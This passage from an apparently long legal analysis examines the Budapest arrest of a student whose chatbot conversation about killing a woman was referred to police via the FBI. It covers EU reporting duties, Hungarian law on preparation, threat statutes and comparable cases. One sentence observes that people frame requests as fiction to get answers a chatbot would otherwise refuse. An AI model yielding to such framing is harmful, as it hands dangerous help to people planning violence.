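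Police needed about one day in that case and four in Budapest. One likely reason is that a social media post already contains the evidence, whereas the detectives in November had to obtain a private conversation. In the January case, the person receiving the messages noticed the threats. A chatbot conversation has no human recipient, so usually only the company can report a threat.

### How the police may have obtained the chat

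The police statement that Ancsy reprinted names no legal instrument for obtaining the chat. There are several possibilities:

- The company may have attached the conversation to its referral, and the FBI may have sent a summary first and the text later. In an emergency American law allows the company to do this, and nobody would have had to ask it for anything more.
- The FBI may have made an emergency request after the referral, perhaps on behalf of the Hungarian police. This fits the time pressure that police described, and would also explain where the application's data came from.
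- An American court may have issued a warrant. That is possible within four days, but harder to justify if the suspected crime had no link to the United States apart from the company.
- Hungary may have asked the United States for mutual legal assistance, a formal request from one state to another for evidence. This often takes months, so it is an unlikely source for a chat that police read within days.
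- A Hungarian authority may have sent an order directly to the company or its European representative. New European rules have made this easier since August 2026.

One of the first two seems most likely. In the Győr case two months earlier, Origo reported that investigators had received documents showing what the boy wrote to the chatbot. The FBI presumably passed them on from the company.

How the police obtained the conversation could matter if the Budapest case goes to court. Boczán writes that information shared through the joint unit may be used only to detect crimes. To use it as evidence, the police need mutual legal assistance, unless the side that shared it agrees otherwise. If the conversation is also on the phone or computer that detectives seized in their Budapest search, the police may be able to use that copy instead of the one that came through the FBI.

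### The Brazilian case

Brazilian police have described a similar route in more detail in the June 2026 case of the farmer accused of planning to kill his son. According to Correio Braziliense's *Pai usou IA para planejar morte do filho de 8 anos* (2026), the FBI shared OpenAI's information with CyberLab, a unit of the Brazilian justice ministry. CyberLab passed the case to the Espírito Santo state civil police, who received it on 16 June. The messages gave 20 June as the date of the planned killing, and police arrested the man on 19 June.

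Gazeta News' *Alerta enviado após conversas no ChatGPT ajuda a impedir plano de pai* (2026) reports that in those three days, detectives identified him, confirmed that he had a son, and asked a court for warrants to search his property and detain him. Brazilian police therefore took the evidence to a court before the arrest, whereas in Budapest the arrest came first. The Brazilian messages also gave a court more to consider, because besides the date, the man had written that he had tried to hire a killer for 50,000 reais. He admitted writing the messages but denied meaning to act on them.

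Gazeta's *Conversa com IA ajuda polícia a prender pai por planejar morte* quotes a police chief as saying that the AI company supplied the material, in files that the authorities forwarded. If that is right, Brazilian police could read the messages without first getting an order against OpenAI. This is some evidence of how Hungarian detectives got the messages in their case, though the two referrals may have worked differently.

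The man's lawyer says the files lacked ChatGPT's replies. If so, the American emergency exception may be part of the reason. It covers only communications that relate to the emergency, and a cautious company may read that as only the user's threats. But the replies are part of the same exchange, and Pfefferkorn treats them, like the user's prompts, as contents of a communication. A company allowed to disclose the threats can therefore probably disclose the replies too.

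The Brazilian justice ministry counted this as only the third case of its kind in the country, according to Gazeta News. Hungary, with less than a twentieth of Brazil's population, announced two such cases in the autumn alone. The Hungarian cases came later in the year, when at least OpenAI was making many more referrals. The close link between the FBI and the NNI may also bring more cases to Hungary or make the police there more willing to publicise them.

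### What European law adds

American law permits a company to report a threat, and European Union law may require it to. A company that offers a chatbot to people in the EU has to follow EU rules even if its headquarters are in California, and the student had lived in Hungary for years.

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are under way or are likely to happen, according to *What is the notification obligation pursuant to Article 18*, a page by Germany's federal criminal police (BKA). A provider that learns of anything giving rise to such a suspicion must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has.

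Suspicion is a lower threshold than a credible and imminent risk, so if Article 18 covers chatbots, a company that applies OpenAI's standard in Europe could break the law by not reporting a credible threat with no date. The article also requires more material than the American exception covers, since "all relevant information" would normally include the chatbot's replies.

The member state concerned can be the one where the crime is likely to happen, or where the suspect or the victim lives. If a company cannot tell which state that is, the article, headed *Notification of suspicions of criminal offences*, requires it to inform Europol (the EU's police agency), the authorities in the state where it has its European establishment or legal representative, or both.

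The Budapest report does not fit these rules well. By 8 November the FBI knew that the user had some link to Hungary. If the company also knew this, Article 18 would have required it to inform the Hungarian authorities; otherwise, it should have informed its European home state or Europol. On a literal reading, telling only the FBI would satisfy neither rule, even though the warning eventually reached the Hungarian police. The company may also have informed a European authority, but the Hungarian police mention only the FBI.

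All this assumes that the chatbot is a hosting service, which the act defines as one that stores information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT saves conversations so that users can return to them, which looks like hosting. But people mostly use it to get answers, and the model writes much of the text that the company stores. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between Search and Platform*, conclude that ChatGPT is a hosting service, a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. They point out that it stores what users type as well as custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up. However, they first have to argue that search engines are hosting services, because the act is ambiguous about that.

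The European Commission has since taken up part of this view. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and called it a "hybrid service", as Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports. The extra duties start to apply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Article 18 already binds hosting services of every size, so it does not depend on the designation or the January deadline. But designating ChatGPT a search engine does not settle whether it is also a hosting service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions raised by the designation to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds.

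OpenAI's conduct is weak evidence that ChatGPT is a hosting service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT among the services it covers, and describes how the company handles notices and complaints under articles written for hosting services and platforms. But the report also covers a developer forum and a video generator, to which those articles apply more obviously. It does not discuss Article 18, and it records no orders from member states in 2025 to remove illegal content or provide information.

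Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed an authority in one EU member state to order a provider's establishment or representative in another to produce data, without first asking the authorities there for legal assistance. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, meaning an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety. A judge must issue or approve any order for the content of messages, and the suspected offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Preparation for homicide meets that threshold in Hungary.

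On Sunday 8 November, a Hungarian judge could have ordered the company to hand over the conversation if the regulation covered this chatbot, and the police could have read it by Monday. Coverage is uncertain here too. The regulation covers services that let people communicate with each other, but it includes other services that store or process users' data only if storage is a defining part of what they offer. The police statement mentions no European order, and detectives who already had FBI agents on the case may not have needed one. Such an order also requires an existing suspicion, and without the company's report nobody in Hungary would have known the conversation existed.

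Data protection law also applies to the referral. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to pass on someone's data. A duty under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act would provide one. Without that duty, the company could argue that it was protecting another person's life, or that it had a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime, an interest the regulation's preamble recognises. OpenAI (2026) names its Irish company as the data controller for users in the European Economic Area, meaning the company responsible for how their data is used. If OpenAI made the Budapest referral, it would have to justify doing so under these rules.

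Sending the report through the United States is harder to justify than making the report. The regulation restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, and a company that could have contacted Europol or authorities in Budapest or Dublin would have to explain why it contacted the FBI. Speed may be a good reason, because FBI agents were working alongside the Hungarian police. The data may also have been in the United States already, under arrangements that let American companies process European data there. No court or data protection authority is known to have ruled on a chatbot referral of this kind.

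The same regulation lets the student ask the company what data it holds about her and who it shared that data with, which could tell her more than the police have published. The company might be able to delay or limit its answer while the investigation continues, but a full answer would show when it reported her, which authorities it told, and whether it sent them the chatbot's replies.

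## When describing a killing becomes a crime

Hungarian police suspected the student of preparing a homicide, although the only thing they have described her doing is writing to a chatbot. Hungarian law makes it a crime to prepare to kill someone, but not to think about it. A written conversation is hard to classify because it puts the thought into words without necessarily bringing the killing any closer.

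Hungarian law divides an intentional crime into three stages: preparation, attempt and completion. Gál (2018), in *Az előkészületi cselekmények büntetendővé nyilvánításának egyes típusairól*, describes preparation as the stage at which a person's intention and conduct first appear in the outside world. The danger to the victim is still remote, so preparation is punishable only where the criminal code expressly makes it so.

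Lawmakers made preparation punishable for robbery but not for theft, and the results can look odd. Molnár explains in *A stádiumtan alapjai*, a teaching text from the University of Szeged, that buying a ski mask for a robbery has consequences in criminal law, but forging a key to steal from a flat does not. By Gál's count, the present code punishes preparation for more than sixty offences, compared with nearly twenty when the codes of 1961 and 1978 took effect. He thinks many of these provisions mainly serve to reassure the public that the state is ready to act. Homicide is one of the less controversial of these offences.

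### The acts that count as preparation

Section 11 of the Criminal Code lists the acts that can count as preparation, each only if the person does it in order to commit the crime. The list below follows the English translation of the Hungarian National Assembly's *Act C of 2012 on the Criminal Code*, as in force on 1 March 2025.

- **Providing conditions.** The person secures something that the crime requires or that makes it easier, such as a weapon, a copied key or the victim's timetable. Nobody else has to be involved.
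- **Inviting.** The person asks someone else to commit the crime. Gál notes that courts treat trying to persuade someone as an invitation, so it does not have to succeed. If it does succeed and the other person goes ahead, the inviter becomes an instigator and faces the same range of punishment as the killer.
- **Offering.** The person volunteers to commit the crime, for example by telling a jealous husband that he would get rid of the rival.
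- **Undertaking.** The person commits himself to doing it, typically by accepting a request.
- **Agreeing to commit the crime jointly.** Two or more people settle that they will do it together.

Section 11 does not define offering or undertaking. The Országgyűlés' *2012. évi . . . törvény a Büntető Törvénykönyvről* (2012) uses the Hungarian verbs *ajánlkozik* and *vállalkozik*, which are close in meaning and normally imply that someone else is listening.

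Under section 160(3), preparing a homicide carries one to five years in prison. Homicide itself carries five to fifteen years, or ten to twenty years or life if it was premeditated. An attempt has the same range as the completed crime, so moving from preparation to attempt can raise the maximum from five years to life. Preparing to cause grievous bodily harm, without planning to kill, carries at most one year.

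People who prepare a crime can escape punishment if they voluntarily give it up before starting to commit it. Someone who invited others to commit the crime, or offered or undertook to commit it, can also escape punishment by withdrawing the statement to prevent the crime, provided that nobody starts to commit it. Reporting the preparation to the authorities in time has the same effect. If the preparation was itself a crime, such as buying an illegal gun, that crime remains punishable.

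### Whether the Budapest chat was preparation

The argument that the student's conversation was preparation has four premises, and all of them must be true:

1. She wrote the messages.
2. When she wrote them, she aimed to kill the woman.
3. Writing them was one of the acts listed in section 11.
4. She did not voluntarily give up the plan.

Nobody seems to dispute that she wrote the messages, but she disputes that she aimed to carry out the killing, and without that aim there is no crime of preparation. The Kúria (2026), Hungary's supreme court, ruled in a decision published in June that an activity is preparation only if the person does it to commit a crime they really want to carry out. The court regarded merely communicating the thought of a crime as entirely different. The defendant in that case had made numerous death threats against the victim and the victim's family over more than two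 and a half years. The court held that without an intention to kill, those threats amounted to harassment. A lower court had probably convicted the defendant of preparation, because the Kúria also considered whether a sentence has to change when the correct offence carries a different range of punishment.

This decision helps the student. If years of death threats against real people are not preparation when the speaker does not mean to kill, a conversation with a chatbot is not preparation either unless she meant it. The court held that preparation requires a real aim to kill, but it did not hold that having this aim and telling someone about it is enough. Even if prosecutors proved her aim, they would still have to show that typing the plan was one of the listed acts.

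### Offering a killing to a chatbot

Inviting and agreeing hardly fit the police summary, in which the user planned to do everything herself. The code also describes joint offenders as persons who act together, each knowing what the other is doing, and a chatbot is not a person under Hungarian law.

Offering and undertaking are harder to rule out, because section 11 does not mention a recipient. A prosecutor could argue that the commitment itself matters, so if the user declared in earnest that she would kill the woman, it should make no difference who or what received the message. This reading is not far-fetched. In *A bűncselekmény elkövetésére irányuló szándék felhívás nélküli kinyilvánítása mint büntetendő cselekmény*, Gál (2020) examined whether declaring an intention to commit a crime can be punishable without any invitation, after a uniformity decision of the Kúria, which binds other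 courts, had revived interest in preparation.

Still, an offer or undertaking probably has to be made to another person. Punishing such statements before anyone has acted makes sense because the other person makes the crime more likely. They may pay for it, supply a weapon or hold the speaker to the promise, which may make it harder for the speaker to back out. Someone who tells a chatbot they will kill has not promised it to anyone. The rule on withdrawal supports this view, because taking back an offer can prevent a crime mainly when someone else might rely on it, and telling a chatbot about a change of mind would prevent very little.

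Employees of the chatbot company may read the conversation, so a declaration to a chatbot can reach a human. But the user was not offering them anything, and in this case the company informed the FBI. The code also allows punishment only for acts that were already punishable when committed, so a court should hesitate to stretch the word "offer" to fit a new technology.

No Hungarian court appears to have ruled on this. The Kúria's June decision concerned threats against people, and Gál was writing before ChatGPT existed.

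### Whether a written plan is a condition

Prosecutors could instead argue that writing the plan provided a condition for the killing. Gál considers the Hungarian definition extremely broad, and anything that makes the crime easier is enough. A plan does this, because someone who has settled on the weapon and the way in is more likely to succeed than someone who acts on impulse. Typing the plan out may also help them work through the details.

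This argument would also apply to a plan in someone's head, which has the same effect, yet thoughts are not punishable. If writing the plan down were enough, guilt would depend on whether a person keeps notes. *A bűncselekmény elkövetésére irányuló szándék kinyilvánításának büntetőjogi értékelése* (2023), a student paper from Szeged, states the general principle that the law does not punish intention itself and that preparation consists of acts that show in the outside world. Words on a screen are trivially part of the outside world, but they do not necessarily put the intended victim in more danger than the thought did.

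Some written plans do more than describe a killing. A map drawn for an accomplice is a tool. A list of the hours when the victim is alone contains information that somebody had to collect, and collecting it would be the act of preparation.

The police summary mentions an open window. If the user went to the house to look for a way in, that would count as preparation, and the chat would be evidence of it. But the two women knew each other, so she may have remembered the window from a visit, or she may have made it up. Police have not reported any sign that she watched the house.

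Police may regard the conversation as evidence of preparation rather than as the preparation itself. They wrote that, according to the chat, the user was preparing to kill, which fits either view. But on the published facts, the claim that she did one of the things listed in section 11 looks like the weakest part of the case. That claim would be stronger if the chatbot's unpublished replies contained practical help, or if her devices showed that she had looked up the woman's movements.

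Withdrawal could matter too. Suppose that, while drunk, she did want to kill the woman, and that a court accepted the conversation as preparation. If she dropped the idea once she was sober, without knowing that anyone had noticed, section 11 would exempt her from punishment. Four days passed between the FBI's message and the arrest, and police have not reported any further step by her in that time. This doesn't prove she had given up, since she could have been waiting for an opportunity. Her own account also complicates the argument, because someone who has truly forgotten a plan can hardly have decided to abandon it.

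### Four versions of the case

The boundaries are easier to see if the facts change step by step. In each version below, the user really does want to kill the woman, so only the user's conduct matters.

If the user only describes the killing, she is putting a thought into words, which is probably not preparation even though she means it. A court could disagree if it treated an earnest declaration as an undertaking. The result is uncomfortable because the user is dangerous and the police have good reason to look for her. They might be able to warn the woman she means to kill, but they would have little to charge the user with.

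**She asks the chatbot for help and gets it.** She might ask how to open a window silently from outside. If the answer tells her something useful that she did not know, she has made the killing easier for herself, which is preparation. It does not matter whether the answer came from a machine or a library book. If the chatbot could also place orders and she had it buy a knife, that would be preparation too.

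If the chatbot refuses, the user has only tried to prepare. Gál explains that attempting ordinary preparation is not a crime, although attempting a preparatory act that the code makes a separate offence can be. A refusal can therefore protect the user from criminal liability as well as protect the intended victim. Two people could type the same question with the same intention, and only the one who got an answer would have committed a crime. The missing replies in the Budapest case therefore matter for the legal classification as well as for judging how serious the suspect was.

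**She obtains a weapon for the purpose.** This is a typical act of preparation, like buying the ski mask. The purpose is usually hard to prove, since most people buy knives for cooking, but here the chat would be very strong evidence. A knife that was already in her kitchen is different because she did not obtain it for the killing, although packing it in a bag to take to the house would probably count as preparation. Police have not mentioned finding a knife in the student's flat.

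Polt, Pallagi and Schubauer (2020) set a similar problem in *Büntetőjog a gyakorlatban*, a casebook for police students. A student decides to commit a massacre at his university and publishes a poem about it on his blog. He joins a shooting club, practises regularly, gets a firearms licence and immediately buys a 9 mm pistol with ammunition. Later he posts an explanation of the "great deed". The casebook leaves readers to classify his conduct. The pistol is clearly a condition for the killings, and an otherwise legal purchase can still be preparation. If the student had published only the poem, his case would raise much the same doubts as the Budapest chat.

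**She goes to the house.** An attempt starts when a person begins to commit the crime. According to Gál, the usual test in Hungarian law is whether the person has carried out part of the conduct that the offence describes. This test gives little guidance for homicide, because the code defines it as killing another person and doesn't specify how. Hungarian lawyers therefore also consider whether the victim's life is in actual danger. Gál cites a German example in which someone who touches a gun's trigger intending to kill has already begun an attempt.

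By that measure, travelling to the house with a knife is still preparation, and standing under the window probably is too. Climbing in while the woman is at home is close to an attempt and may be one. Attacking her with the knife is certainly an attempt. If the user climbs in but voluntarily turns back, the code exempts her from punishment for preparing or attempting the killing, but she can still be guilty of entering the house illegally.

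### The Győr case and threat offences

A threat offence is the crime of threatening violence. The threat itself does harm by frightening people or forcing the authorities to react, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the speaker meant to carry it out. To convict someone of preparing a killing, they must prove that the person really intended to kill, but not that anyone felt threatened.

Police suspected the 16-year-old from Győr of threatening to commit a terrorist act, which Origo reports carries a penalty of two to eight years. Infostart's *Iskolai mészárlást tervezett a győri fiú, az FBI is közbeavatkozott* (2026) quotes the police as writing that he had "held out the prospect" of violence against groups and individuals and discussed the preparations with the chatbot. In one of the published lines, he wrote that there could be no mercy and that "you" must be able to carry out what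 you have planned. This sounds more like someone urging himself on than trying to frighten anyone. Police seized his phone and computer, and the reports do not mention a weapon. 444 noted that police publicised the arrest with an action video set to metal music.

The threat carries a heavier penalty than preparing a homicide, but the boy's age reduces the difference. Under the rules for juveniles that Polt and colleagues reprint, a court can sentence someone who was at least sixteen at the time to between one month and five years for an offence of this gravity. Both suspects would therefore face a maximum of five years.

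Police warned parents in September that children as young as twelve can be held criminally responsible. The code normally sets the age of criminal responsibility at fourteen and lowers it to twelve only for a few grave crimes. These include homicide under section 160(1) and (2) but not preparation for homicide under section 160(3), so a twelve-year-old who had only planned a killing apparently could not be prosecuted for it.

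The case of the teenager in Vas county who announced a school massacre on social media helps in comparing the two suspicions.

| | Vas county, February 2025 | Győr, September 2026 | Budapest, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the suspect wrote | Social media post | Chatbot | Chatbot |
| Target | His school, which he did not name | Groups and individuals | A woman and her family |
| Items seized | Fifteen blades, three airsoft rifles | Phone, computer | Phone, computer |
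| Suspected offence | Preparation for homicide | Threatening a terrorist act | Preparation for homicide |

In the student's case, the simplest explanation is that the terrorism offence did not fit. In Hungarian law, terrorism involves aims such as intimidating the population or coercing a state, and killing an acquaintance for private reasons has no such aim. Harassment would not fit well either. In the Kúria's case, the defendant directed threats at the victim and the family, but nothing suggests that the woman in Budapest received any of the messages. If police wanted to treat the conversation as a crime, preparation was probably the only serious option.

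They had more choice of charges in the boy's case. They could use preparation for homicide or the separate offence of preparing a terrorist act, which Gál places in section 315(1) of the code. The boy's discussion of weapons with the chatbot is closer to preparation than anything they have published about the student.

They may have thought his plans too vague, since their account of his chat, unlike their account of the student's, identifies no intended victim. But vagueness alone did not stop them in Vas county, where, according to Economx, the teenager wrote that he would kill everyone at his school and then himself, without naming the school. They may have acted in that case because of the blades in the house.

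The audience does not explain the pattern either. A public post is the natural place for a threat, because people can read it and be frightened. If the audience had determined the suspected offence, police would have suspected the Vas county teenager of a threat offence and both chatbot users of preparation, but only the student's case fits.

Detectives may simply have chosen the offence that seemed closest to each text when they had to act quickly. Prosecutors can later charge a different offence from the one first suspected, or drop the case.

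### Whether a threat needs a human recipient

The boy's case depends on whether a person can threaten anybody by writing to a chatbot. Under the Hungarian code's general definition, a threat means holding out the prospect of serious harm in a way that can cause serious fear in the person threatened. According to the police, the boy held out the prospect of violence. But the chatbot was not the target, and no report suggests that anyone he wrote about saw the messages before the police became involved.

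A court could call this a threat in only two ways. It could decide that a threat is complete before it reaches anyone it might frighten, but a threat would then be hard to distinguish from an announcement that nobody hears. Or it could treat the company's reviewers as the recipients, although the boy was not writing to them and may not have known they existed. The public has an interest in stopping someone who discusses a mass killing, but that interest fits an offence of preparation better than an offence of threatening.

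Florida Statute 836.10 covers written and electronic threats to kill, and threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, if the person sends, posts or transmits the threat in a way that allows someone else to view it. The target does not have to receive the threat, and apparently nobody has to read it.

Prosecutors are using this law against a woman in Lee County over messages she sent to Anthropic's Claude. According to the arrest report, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, she wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. The next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers reported the conversation, and officers arrested her at home without incident. She described the conversation as a diary.

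Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September, under the part of the statute about mass shootings and terrorism. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, for 2 November. Tom's Hardware published its report before that hearing, when no court had tested the accusation.

Her description of the conversation as a diary could be a serious defence. People usually write diaries for themselves, and someone who writes a threat in a notebook and locks it in a drawer has not sent it to anyone. If she believed that only software would process her entries, she could argue that she had not sent anyone a threat by writing to Claude.

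The wording of the statute is against her, though. As Tom's Hardware quotes it, the law depends on whether another person *may* view the message, not on whether the writer wanted anyone to. She sent the text to a company whose employees could view it, and some did.

Taken literally, that wording could make it a felony to type a threat in a private note on a phone, but not to write the same words on paper. Many phones copy private notes to a company's servers, where an employee might be able to open them. A court could avoid criminalizing such notes by requiring that the writer address the threat to someone, or at least expect a person to see it.

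American constitutional law provides another limit. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. A woman who thought she was keeping a diary could argue that she never considered other readers. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic warns users in its published policies that it may disclose data to prevent serious harm. That reply would be stronger if they could show she had read the policies.

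The earlier Florida case, in which OpenAI reported a man who had written about killing his former girlfriend, gives little guidance. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, under the same statute, so no trial tested whether a message to a chatbot counts as one that another person may view. His conviction shows that prosecutors can use the law this way when the defendant does not contest it.

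Two other cases from August, also reported by Tom's Hardware, ended differently. In San Antonio, Texas, police arrested a 22-year-old man on a felony charge of making a terroristic threat, over questions to an Anthropic chatbot about shooting at a nearby elementary school. In San Francisco, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a conversation with Claude and wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest him, and prosecutors did not charge him. Differences between Texas and California law, or facts known only to the police, may explain the outcomes. Based on the published facts, a threat against a named man by someone who says he has a rifle looks at least as serious as questions about shooting at a school.

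If the student had written the same messages in Florida, prosecutors there could probably have charged her with making a threat more easily than Hungarian prosecutors could prove preparation. The messages, as police summarise them, described killing a real woman, and the company's employees could view them. Florida prosecutors would have to show that the words were a threat, but not that she planned to carry it out, which Hungarian law requires for preparation.

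## Intent, drunkenness and the decision to release her

To convict the student of preparing a homicide, Hungarian prosecutors would have to prove what she wanted when she wrote to the chatbot. In most homicide cases, a court can infer this from what the accused did to the victim. The student is not accused of touching anyone, and the published evidence consists of the police's summary of the conversation and their paraphrase of her answer.

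### What counts as a purpose

Hungarian law requires a stricter form of intent for preparation than for most crimes. Under section 7 of the Criminal Code, a crime is intentional if the person desired the consequences or merely accepted them. A man who burns down his house for the insurance, knowing that a lodger is asleep upstairs, can be guilty of homicide even if he did not set out to kill the lodger. Section 11 punishes preparation only if the person acts "for the purpose of committing a criminal offence". A person therefore prepares a homicide only if they aim to kill, and accepting that somebody might die is not enough.

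A purpose can be conditional. Someone who writes that he will kill a woman if she turns him down may have a real plan, because he has decided what to do if that happens. But a purpose requires a decision, and people also write about killing without having made one.

The Budapest conversation, as police summarise it, mentioned a weapon and a way in, so it went further than wishing another person dead. A chat log expressing only such a wish would typically contain complaints and curses but no method.

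Fantasy is harder to rule out, because people fantasise in detail and return to the same scene for weeks. The most useful sign in a log is probably the kind of question the user asks. Someone who enjoys imagining the attack wants more of the scene, while someone who is planning it wants to know when the family will be out. Fiction usually begins with a request for a story or a character, so it is less likely if the log contains no such request. Finding one does not prove that the user was writing fiction, because people also use these requests to get answers that a chatbot would otherwise refuse.

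Angry outbursts are the hardest to judge, because a furious person may briefly mean every word. The times of the messages help distinguish a single late-night burst, followed the next morning by ordinary questions about coursework, from a plan that the user returns to when calm.

Some people threaten violence to get attention, as the teenager in Vas county said he had done. That explanation is less plausible for a private conversation with a chatbot, because the user has no audience.

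A log can therefore make some readings more likely than others, but it rarely settles the matter without evidence from outside the conversation. Investigators would look for a purchase made for the attack, searches for the woman's address or timetable, messages to her, and location data that put the suspect near her house. Finding none of this on the student's phone and computer would help the student, though less than it would help someone accused of planning a shooting, because a plan that needs only a kitchen knife and a window the user already knows about leaves few traces.

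An older British case shows how conduct can remove doubt about intent. Jaswant Singh Chail had told a chatbot "girlfriend" that he meant to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and he was carrying a loaded crossbow when police stopped him at Windsor Castle in 2021. Fortune (2023) reported that he pleaded guilty to having the crossbow with intent to injure the queen. The judge concluded that he had lost touch with reality and become psychotic. A disturbed or drunk person can still form an intent.

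### The Palm Beach County case

Detectives in Palm Beach County had much more than a chat log in the case of the Florida man whom OpenAI reported over his former girlfriend. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) describes the case from court records. In May 2026, OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, without a court order, of messages the 25-year-old had sent ChatGPT over about two months. They described killing the woman and then himself. The FBI informed the county sheriff's office, whose deputies arrested him six days later, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*.

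The man had written that he was tracking the woman's schedule and had bought a rifle, a pistol, a shotgun and latex gloves, according to the affidavit quoted in Infobae's *Condenan a hombre de Florida que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026). He also described a plan to wait with flowers in the car park of her gym and shoot her if she rejected him.

IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* reports that a deputy who read the messages saw "rehearsal and planning" in them rather than "vague emotional outbursts". But people also rehearse things they never do, and the deputy read only half of the exchange because the file did not include ChatGPT's replies. The lawyer for the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported in June also complained that the replies were missing. OpenAI may therefore often leave them out, and if the Budapest case also involved OpenAI, the Hungarian police may not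 have them either.

The strongest evidence came from the woman. She told deputies that she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. After she blocked him, he kept texting her from app-generated numbers, and she saved screenshots. World Journal's *華男意圖強姦、殺害前女友 AI向警局透露犯罪計畫* reports that one text mentioned a community centre while she was there. She had not gone to the police for fear of making things worse. Detectives compared the anonymous texts with the ChatGPT messages and, Colton reports, found details that pointed to him. The texts also showed that he was acting on his obsession outside the chat.

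Some of what he told ChatGPT may have been untrue. He wrote about buying firearms, but his lawyer said he owned none. If that is true, he made up the claims that most suggested an attack was near, and a reviewer at OpenAI could hardly have known.

On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a communication device, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. The judge withheld adjudication, accepting the plea without entering a formal conviction, and imposed eight years' probation. The man may not possess weapons or contact the woman. She had agreed to the deal before the judge accepted it.

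None of the three charges required proof that he would have killed her. His plea establishes that he stalked and threatened her, but not whether he had the kind of purpose that Hungarian prosecutors would have to prove against the student. Judging by what the police have published, the prosecutors would have much less evidence to work with.

| Evidence | Palm Beach County | Budapest |
|---|---|---|
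| Period of the messages | About two months | Not published |
| Contact with the intended victim | Threatening texts from several numbers | None reported |
| The intended victim's account | She feared him and kept screenshots | Not published |
| Weapons | He claimed to have several; his lawyer says he had none | A knife in the plan; no report that police found one |
| Interest in her movements | He wrote that he was tracking her schedule | An open window in the plan; no reported visit |

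### Her answer to the police

The student answered that she was drunk, that she does not remember the chat, and that she has no intention of killing anyone. Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others.

The conversation took place on 8 November at the latest. Police arrested her four days later, too late for a blood test to show whether she had been drunk. Investigators would have to rely on card payments, messages to friends, witnesses, or a comparison between her typing in the chat and her usual typing. If she wrote about the killing on several days, one drunken evening would explain only part of what she wrote.

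Her claim not to remember is plausible if she had drunk a lot. Heavy drinking can stop the brain from storing memories while the person keeps talking quite coherently, so a detailed plan does not refute her claim. Her chatbot account might, if it shows that she reopened the conversation the next day or deleted it. Infostart reports that she does not remember *the details*. If that is accurate, detectives could also ask what she does remember.

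Forgetting is not a defence, because someone can want a thing in the evening and not remember it by morning. It also weakens her denial, because if she cannot remember writing the messages, she cannot remember what she meant by them and can only say that such a plan would be unlike her. But someone making up an excuse could have found a better one, such as that she had been writing a thriller. She gave up that excuse by claiming to remember nothing, which makes her answer a little more believable, though a frightened suspect just after an arrest may not weigh her answers so carefully.

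As the police worded it, her denial concerns only what she intends now. That matters for pre-trial detention, which depends partly on what a suspect is likely to do next, but it does not answer the accusation.

She does not have to prove any of this. *2017. évi XC. törvény a büntetőeljárásról* (Országos Bírósági Hivatal, 2017), the Hungarian text of the Code of Criminal Procedure, requires the accuser to prove the charge and forbids anyone to make defendants prove their innocence. If the evidence fits a drunken fantasy as well as it fits a plan, a court should acquit her.

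### Why drunkenness is not a defence but can still matter

Section 17 of the Criminal Code exempts people from punishment if a mental disorder left them unable to recognise the consequences of what they did, or to act on that recognition. If the disorder only limited these abilities, the court may reduce the punishment without limit. Under section 18, neither rule applies to anyone who commits a crime while drunk or otherwise intoxicated through their own fault, for example by choosing to drink all evening. Someone whose drink another person had spiked could still rely on section 17.

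The student therefore cannot escape punishment by arguing that she was too drunk to understand what she was doing. But that argument comes up only once the prosecution has shown that she committed the crime, and purpose is an element of the crime of preparation. As worded, Section 18 does not relieve the prosecution of having to prove that purpose.

A prosecutor could object that this in effect restores drunkenness as a defence. If section 18 treats drunk offenders as responsible, a court should infer their intentions from their outward behaviour, as it would with sober ones. This objection is reasonable in a stabbing, where the behaviour includes the choice of weapon and the place of the wound. It is weaker in the Budapest case, because the only behaviour police have described is the conversation, and its interpretation is in dispute. The code does not specify how to prove the purpose of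 a drunk person who has only written something.

Her drunkenness can also count against her as evidence. Alcohol makes people exaggerate, but it also makes them less guarded, and a prosecutor could say that she revealed a hatred she normally hid. Even real hatred would not by itself show that she intended to kill. If she had written similar things when sober, the drinking would hardly matter.

### Custody and pre-trial detention

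The rules below come from njt.hu's English translation of *Act XC of 2017 on the Code of Criminal Procedure* (2017), as in force on 1 March 2022.

To take a suspect into custody, the police need a reasonable suspicion of a crime punishable by imprisonment and one of three further conditions. The only one that fits the student is that a court was likely to order detention or a milder restriction, because the other two cover people whom police catch in the act and cannot identify, and people who disturb a trial. Custody may last at most 72 hours, including any time the suspect has already spent detained, and the police must notify the prosecution within 24 hours.

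The student's custody could therefore have run until some time on Sunday 15 November. The first reports, published shortly after eight on Friday morning, included the prosecution's decision. At most about 32 of the 72 hours had passed by then.

Pre-trial detention requires a reasonable suspicion and at least one of these grounds:

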